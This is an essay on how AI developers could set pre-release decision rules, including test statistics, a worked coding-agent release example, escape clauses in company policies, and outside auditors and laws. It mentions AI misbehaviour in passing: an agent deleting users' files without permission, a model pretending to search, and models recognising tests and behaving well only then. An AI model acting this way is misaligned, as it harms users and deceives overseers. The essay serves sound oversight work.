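A decision rule needs a question narrow enough for a test to answer, such as "How often does the model delete a user's files without permission?" rather than "Is the model safe?" The rule then has to link every possible result to an action. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* does this only in part. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but its finding on whether a model is dangerous also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Such judgment allows a company to correct for a faulty test, but also to explain away the results of a sound one.

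The rule also needs a default for when a test is missing or inconclusive. Without one, a team that runs out of time can release the model because nobody found a problem. If the default is to wait, the people who want the release have a reason to get the test finished.

Testers can also make a model look safe by not trying very hard. The rule should specify how much effort they put into elicitation, or getting the model to show its most dangerous behaviour. OpenAI tests versions of its models that rarely refuse, gives them the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. A rule could also specify how many hours the testers spend and what skills they need.

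The decision rule should specify who may amend it, when, and how publicly. OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without the company's Safety Advisory Group, although the board can reverse them.

Other fields ordinarily fix their criteria before judging the risk, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). AI companies may not know enough yet to do the same. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it can't specify in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks instead for strong arguments that the risk is low, and concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument.

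### How much a clean test can show

A rule also has to demand something that the test can deliver. If a model fails at a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

300 clean trials support the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%. To support a limit of one in a million, the company would need about 3 million clean trials.

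*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses this bound to argue that safety tests are good evidence about common failures and poor evidence about rare ones. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and initially gives even odds that the model is unsafe. To justify release, the test has to shift the odds toward safety by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%, this takes 915 harmless answers in a row. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes about 92,000.

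These figures assume independent trials, but test-writers often produce many prompts from one template. Suppose 300 prompts come from 12 templates, 25 from each, and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. By the standard correction, the 300 prompts carry about as much information as 88 independent ones (300 / (1 + 24 × 0.1)), so the bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Follow-up questions are even less independent, so an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. And if a model can detect a test and behaves well for that reason, even 3 million clean results are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

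Better tests can make up for having few of them. In one of Kaur's examples, a skilled attack would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed attack divides the odds that the model is dangerous by 9, and two independent failures divide them by 81. To use this calculation, testers have to measure the 90% figure by trying the attack on a model they know to be dangerous. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them.

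The test cases also have to resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. Across three releases, a kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. The simulated conversations were also much harder to recognise as tests than ordinary evaluations were.

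The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. Williams and colleagues' main preregistered hypothesis for GPT-5.4 was that the simulation would beat assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The results didn't support it. In the worst case, they predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search at a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. A company with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have passed the model on that forecast. If forecasts can be 20 times too low, a rule that uses them needs a margin of about that size.

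Simulations can still miss rare disasters. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%. For harms this rare, a decision rule has to rely on other evidence, such as that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm or that a safeguard would prevent it.

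### A release rule from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to release a coding agent that sometimes deletes users' files without permission when that is the quickest way to finish a task. The company expects a million tasks a month, and in about 1,000 of them, deleting files without permission will be the quickest way to finish. It decides to accept at most 10 such deletions a month, so the agent may delete files without permission in at most 1% of those 1,000 tasks.

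Before testing starts, the company publishes this rule:

| Deletions in 1,000 tempting tasks | Action |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 3 | Release |
| 4 to 9 | Run 2,000 new tasks. Release if the total is 20 or fewer, otherwise withhold |
| 10 or more | Withhold |

Each task uses a different project, so that the trials are close to independent. Engineers get two weeks to find the instructions and tools that make deletions most likely, and the test uses those. They also run the test on a model they have trained to delete files. If that model deletes files in fewer than 90% of tasks, the test is too weak and doesn't count. If the test isn't finished by the launch date, the launch is postponed until it is. Once the first task has run, any change to the rule applies only to later models.

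An agent with a true rate of 1% has about a 1% chance of passing in the first round and at most a 3.5% chance of reaching a passing total in the second, so it passes less than 5% of the time overall. Requiring 300 clean trials would give the same protection but would also reject most good agents. An agent with a true rate of 0.3% would fail that test about 59% of the time, but would fail the two-round test less than 1% of the time.

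In the first round, the agent deletes files in 6 tasks. The product manager correctly points out that 0.6% is below the limit, but the upper bound is about 1.2%. The rule already covers this, so the company runs another 2,000 tasks and finds 16 more deletions. With 22 deletions in total, the company withholds the agent.

The manager now finds three cases in which the user's instructions could be read as permission. The company could reasonably correct those, but only if it looks just as hard for mistakes in the agent's favour. It asks new graders to check all 3,000 tasks without seeing the first verdicts. They remove the three deletions from the count but add two that the first graders missed, which leaves 21.

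The observed rate is 0.7%, so the agent is probably within the limit. The company is still holding it back because it decided beforehand that doubt would count against release. The company could have defended a cut-off of 21 almost as well when it wrote the rule. But if it moves the cut-off now, the next team with 22 deletions will expect it to move again.

The engineers retrain the agent and test it again on new tasks. Retraining and retesting are legitimate, but each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If the changes did nothing and the true rate stayed at 1%, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts could be as high as 38%. The company should therefore publish how many versions it has tested, and tighten the cut-off if the number grows.

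### Escape clauses

OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to first confirm rigorously that the risks have changed, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

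The last condition is good because two companies with the same clause couldn't keep undercutting each other. But the least careful developer still sets the standard for everyone else, and OpenAI decides whether it has met its own conditions. The test of overall risk also lets small increases add up. Suppose a rival's model creates a 2% chance of a catastrophe, and relaxing safeguards at one other company would add 0.2 percentage points. That company could call the increase small. If five companies reasoned this way, they would raise the overall risk from 2% to 3%.

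Under its current policy, Anthropic aims to follow its recommendations for the whole industry when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. Such a promise is easier to keep because keeping it doesn't put the company behind its rivals, but it has no effect as long as an important rival doesn't follow the recommendations.

A company that can rewrite its rule may not need an escape clause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped this promise to pause only nine months later. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member described the new approach as an alternative to "tying [ourselves]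 to the mast". Ulysses knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them, so he told his crew to ignore him if he begged them to untie him, whereas a company that writes its own policy can release itself.

Suppose rewriting a rule would cost a company $100 million in lost trust. The company will follow the rule if a bad test result means a $20 million delay, but will rewrite it if the delay would cost $500 million. The rule is therefore least likely to hold when the most money is at stake. Making changes public raises the cost of rewriting. Anthropic posts notes on its changes, and it published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A waiting period would raise the cost further, especially if a new version couldn't apply to a model already in testing.

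OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the rules before any of its models reached the Critical level. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting them after the first warning about Astra.

Weak promises may still be useful if governments turn them into law. An early proponent of such "if-then" commitments writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that their past work generally discussed escape clauses and expected the benefits to come through policy rather than voluntary action. That is a reasonable defence of publishing a loose rule, but until there is a law, outsiders shouldn't count on the company to follow its rule when doing so is expensive.

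### When the rule turns out to be wrong

The best objection to fixing rules early is that the people who write them know less than the people who later apply them. A threshold set in 2024 may depend on a test that every model now passes, or treat as dangerous an ability that has since proved harmless. A company that strictly followed such a rule would make worse decisions than one that used its judgement.

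The company can still override the rule if it has to publish what the rule required, what it did instead, why, and whether it already knew the result when it decided. Readers can then tell whether it was correcting a bad rule or had changed its mind because it disliked the result.

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026. On 20 April, after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes, they registered new forecasts from an improved simulation. After seeing the outcomes, they found two errors, and correcting them made their method look worse. In the comparison with OpenAI's difficult prompts, the p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this favourable if the method were no better, rose from 0.006 to 0.047. They published the results from all three stages with the dates, and wrote that the final result shouldn't count as confirmation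 even though its p-value was still below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

A release decision could follow the same pattern. Changing the rule before the test does little harm, since nobody yet knows whom the change will favour. A company that changes the rule afterwards should report the outcome under both versions. In the coding agent example, it would have to report that the agent failed, with 21 deletions against a limit of 20. It would also have to explain why it was releasing the agent anyway, perhaps because it had since found that users could restore deleted files, which might be a good reason. The company should also say what would prove the decision wrong, such as more than 10 permanent losses in the first month, and withdraw the agent if that happens.

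After a company has overridden its decision rule several times, people could check whether the overrides worked out, as Angelova and colleagues did for bail judges. The company may turn out to have good judgement, but it would need to keep a record of the overrides that could also show its judgement was poor.

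## Giving outsiders the power to challenge or stop a decision

A company that writes its own decision rule usually also runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to make an exception. Outsiders could do some of this instead, but that helps only if they gain nothing from a good result and somebody has to act on a bad one. The strongest evidence for this comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

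### Who picks and pays the auditor

Many industrial plants in Gujarat had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors, so an auditor who reported a violation could lose a customer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement. The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, and 233 of them had the new system, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports impact evaluations.

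Each of those 233 plants had to use an auditor the researchers had picked at random. The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to pay for real measurements and leave a modest profit. An independent agency went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, sometimes without taking any readings. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. For every 100 plants, auditors therefore cleared 93, of which at least 52 were over the limit. A plant that passed its audit had at least a 56% chance of being over the limit, compared with 59% for plants overall.

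The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. If emissions stayed the same, about 20% of the plants that passed would be over the limit, instead of 56%. Some firms audited plants under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from finding more honest auditors.

The plants with the new system also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut them most. The auditors couldn't give orders, but the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, which gave the plant's owner a reason to care about an honest report.

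Duflo and colleagues introduced every change except the bonus at the same time, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Central payment looks like the easiest change to copy for AI, since developers could pay a levy into a common fund. A public body could assign assessors from an approved list, and a second team could repeat a sample of their tests.

The accuracy bonus would be harder to copy, because nobody can remeasure the risk that a model will sabotage its developer the way an inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A partial substitute would be to give assessors a model with a planted fault and pay them more if they find it.

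### Effective challenge in banks

US bank supervisors have tried to get honest criticism of models from banks' own staff. Their 2011 guidance asked banks to subject models to "effective challenge", which means critical review by people who can find a model's weaknesses and get something changed. The reviewers need to understand the model. They also need independence, which is easier if they didn't build the model and their pay doesn't depend on it, and enough authority and support from senior managers that other people have to respond.

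The guidance didn't stop JPMorgan from adopting its faulty value-at-risk model less than a year later. A separate department isn't enough either, since Credit Suisse had one and it agreed to the milder scenario for Archegos.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced the 2011 version. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* notes that it sets no enforceable standards. A summary on daily.dev says that the guidance keeps effective challenge but now judges reviewers' independence by how rigorous they are, not by whom they report to. I think it is reasonable not to rely on reporting lines, since Gujarat's auditors had always worked for separate firms, but outsiders can check reporting lines much more easily than they can check how rigorous a reviewer is.

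The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving" (quoted in American Banker). It covers a statistical model that predicts loan defaults, but not a chatbot that summarises a borrower's file for a loan officer. The agencies plan to ask for information about these systems, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). Until they issue further guidance, each bank has to decide for itself who should challenge a chatbot.

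### Assessors inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Sam Altman then promised the same for OpenAI. By the end of November, the two companies had agreed these terms:

| Assessor | Access | Limits on publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
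| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access, including internal tools | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, looking at training, tests and internal use | As above, and OpenAI must confirm what its employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
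| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests for six weeks | As above, and nothing about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Anthropic has given up the most control to outside evaluators. The terms of METR's October review allowed Anthropic to veto publication, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that it has no veto over what METR's embedded team publishes. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

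NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's programme is more restrictive than Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the four assessors but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, after the pilot.

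The ban on publishing anything about internal models matters because the Hugging Face incident happened before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught it. Transluce can study at least one internal model, but it can't tell the public if it finds something alarming there.

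Transluce can report its findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted report. The Verge reported in 2024 that a board committee could delay a launch. If this committee still can, Transluce can at least inform people who have the power to stop a release. The assessors have no such power at either company.

Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they evaluate also vary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, although OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and desks. METR has traditionally declined payment from the companies it evaluates but accepted free access and computing credits. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like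 contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

In all these arrangements the company chooses its assessor, as in the old system in Gujarat. OpenAI also has to approve each of the Transluce staff. Screening them for security problems and conflicts of interest is sensible, but a company could use the same power to keep out a difficult critic.

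The best protection in OpenAI's terms with assessors is that they can report what OpenAI withheld from them. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency". OpenAI can't ask Apollo for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and if OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can say so.

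### Laws in force and laws proposed

Governments could give outsiders powers that a company can't withdraw:

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Power to stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | In force | The European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| EU code of practice | In use, but voluntary | None of its own |
| California's SB 53 | In force | None |
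| California expert panel | Proposed | The state could halt dangerous releases |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Bill | The government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (US) | Bill | Developers would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Discussion draft | The commerce secretary could block a release |
| UK parliamentary committee report | Recommendations | The committee wants the government to fill the gap |

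The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who follow it must bring in independent evaluators for the models that pose the greatest risks, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe enough or they search and can't find anyone qualified. The power to stop a model comes from the Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses to restrict or withdraw a model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before a release, so it may have to act after the model is on sale.

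California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. A company that expects to make much more than that from a release might accept the fine. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom presented an expert panel's recommendations for a power to halt dangerous releases (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

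*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three federal proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent organisations to test models, while SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even the companies' own staff could use them. MONITOR would in effect put into law an approval process that the Trump administration already runs informally.

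Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. It would let the government set safety standards and limit how fast capabilities grow. It has one Republican backer, while the other two have none. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures wouldn't start for 18 months. For comparison, OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first publicly warning about it.

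A White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This could greatly increase the number of assessments without giving the auditors any power over a release.

No British law requires AI companies to cooperate with the country's AI Security Institute. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. It lists the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps. In September, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), had told the committee's chair only that the government was still considering the full range of interventions. A British veto would have limited reach, since American and Chinese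 companies develop most of the leading models.

### Objections to outside power

Assessors may be too close to the people they assess. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, isn't independent and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

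METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, which is evidence against complete capture. Friendship could still soften a judgement without either side noticing, and paying evaluators centrally wouldn't change that. Companies can also influence government regulators, because they help write the laws that regulators enforce. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers could make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release.

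Expertise is also scarce. METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, and assigning assessors at random does little if only two or three teams can do the job. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stresses repeatable tests as well as access and expertise, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would ease the shortage because a less experienced team could rerun a test that specialists had designed.

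A slow review delays the benefits of safe models. In the earlier release example, where releasing a safe model gains 10, the test remains worthwhile for the public unless the delay reduces that gain by more than about 4.8 (3.9 ÷ 0.81). Embedded assessors can shorten the delay by working while the company is still training the model.

Companies also worry that outside assessors will leak their secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Having assessors work at the company on its equipment reduces the risk of leaks but lets the company control the conditions they work under.

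The last objection is that a company can use outsiders' approval to protect itself from blame, as a board can with a fairness opinion it bought or an employer can with a bias audit. A company could reassure people by saying "METR has six people in our offices" even if nobody acted on what those people found. Transluce warns that embedded assessments can't replace other kinds of oversight. Lawmakers can weaken this protection by keeping companies liable after they get approval. SAFE would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

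### From comment to veto

The power to comment is the weakest. In the release example, a company that bears only a small part of the harm expects to gain about 2.9 from releasing a model that the test has flagged. A private comment changes that expected gain only if it persuades the company that the facts are different. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its published risk report in response to METR's comments, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for months.

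Publication is stronger because customers, investors and regulators can react. If their reaction would cost the company more than 2.9, it should withhold the flagged model. METR's published estimate may have led Anthropic to announce sooner that it had met its research-speed threshold, but it probably affected only the timing. New York's experience with hiring software suggests that publication has much less effect when a company can decide for itself that it doesn't have to publish.

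More scrutiny also does little if the regulator doesn't penalise what it finds. In a companion experiment in Gujarat, the same researchers arranged for the regulator to inspect randomly chosen plants about twice as often. Emissions barely changed, apparently because the extra inspections turned up few of the extreme violations that the regulator usually punished.

A rule could require a company to respond publicly to each objection before it releases a model. In Britain, the government has two months to respond to a parliamentary report such as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), but it can disagree. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, can't order anyone to follow its recommendations, but the transportation secretary must reply in writing within 90 days to those addressed to the department. By the board's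 count, recipients of all kinds have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. Some recipients would have made the changes anyway, and the board may avoid recommending changes it knows they will refuse.

Somebody also has to be able to reject a bad answer. ICE officers were supposed to explain in writing why they released people against the tool's recommendation, but usually didn't do so adequately. I would still rank requiring an answer above publication alone, because an answer leaves a record of what the company knew and why it went ahead. There is less evidence for this than for a veto.

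A veto is the only one of these powers that works when the company understands the objection and still wants to release. At the bank where risk managers had to approve riskier mortgages, their involvement cut defaults by more than half. But a veto only helps if its holder is willing to use it. The review board that approved a trial of a fictitious surgical gel had the power to reject it. A team that can only publish but doesn't depend on the company may therefore be a better check than a friendly team with a veto.

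Someone with a veto can also be too cautious. In the release example, 2.4% of the models that pass the test are harmful, so each one released carries an expected loss of about 1.4. A regulator that is blamed for that loss but gets no credit for the benefits would block every model, including the ones that pass, and the public would give up an expected gain of 6.9. To prevent this, a law could require the regulator to decide by a deadline and publish its reasons, and could let the company appeal.
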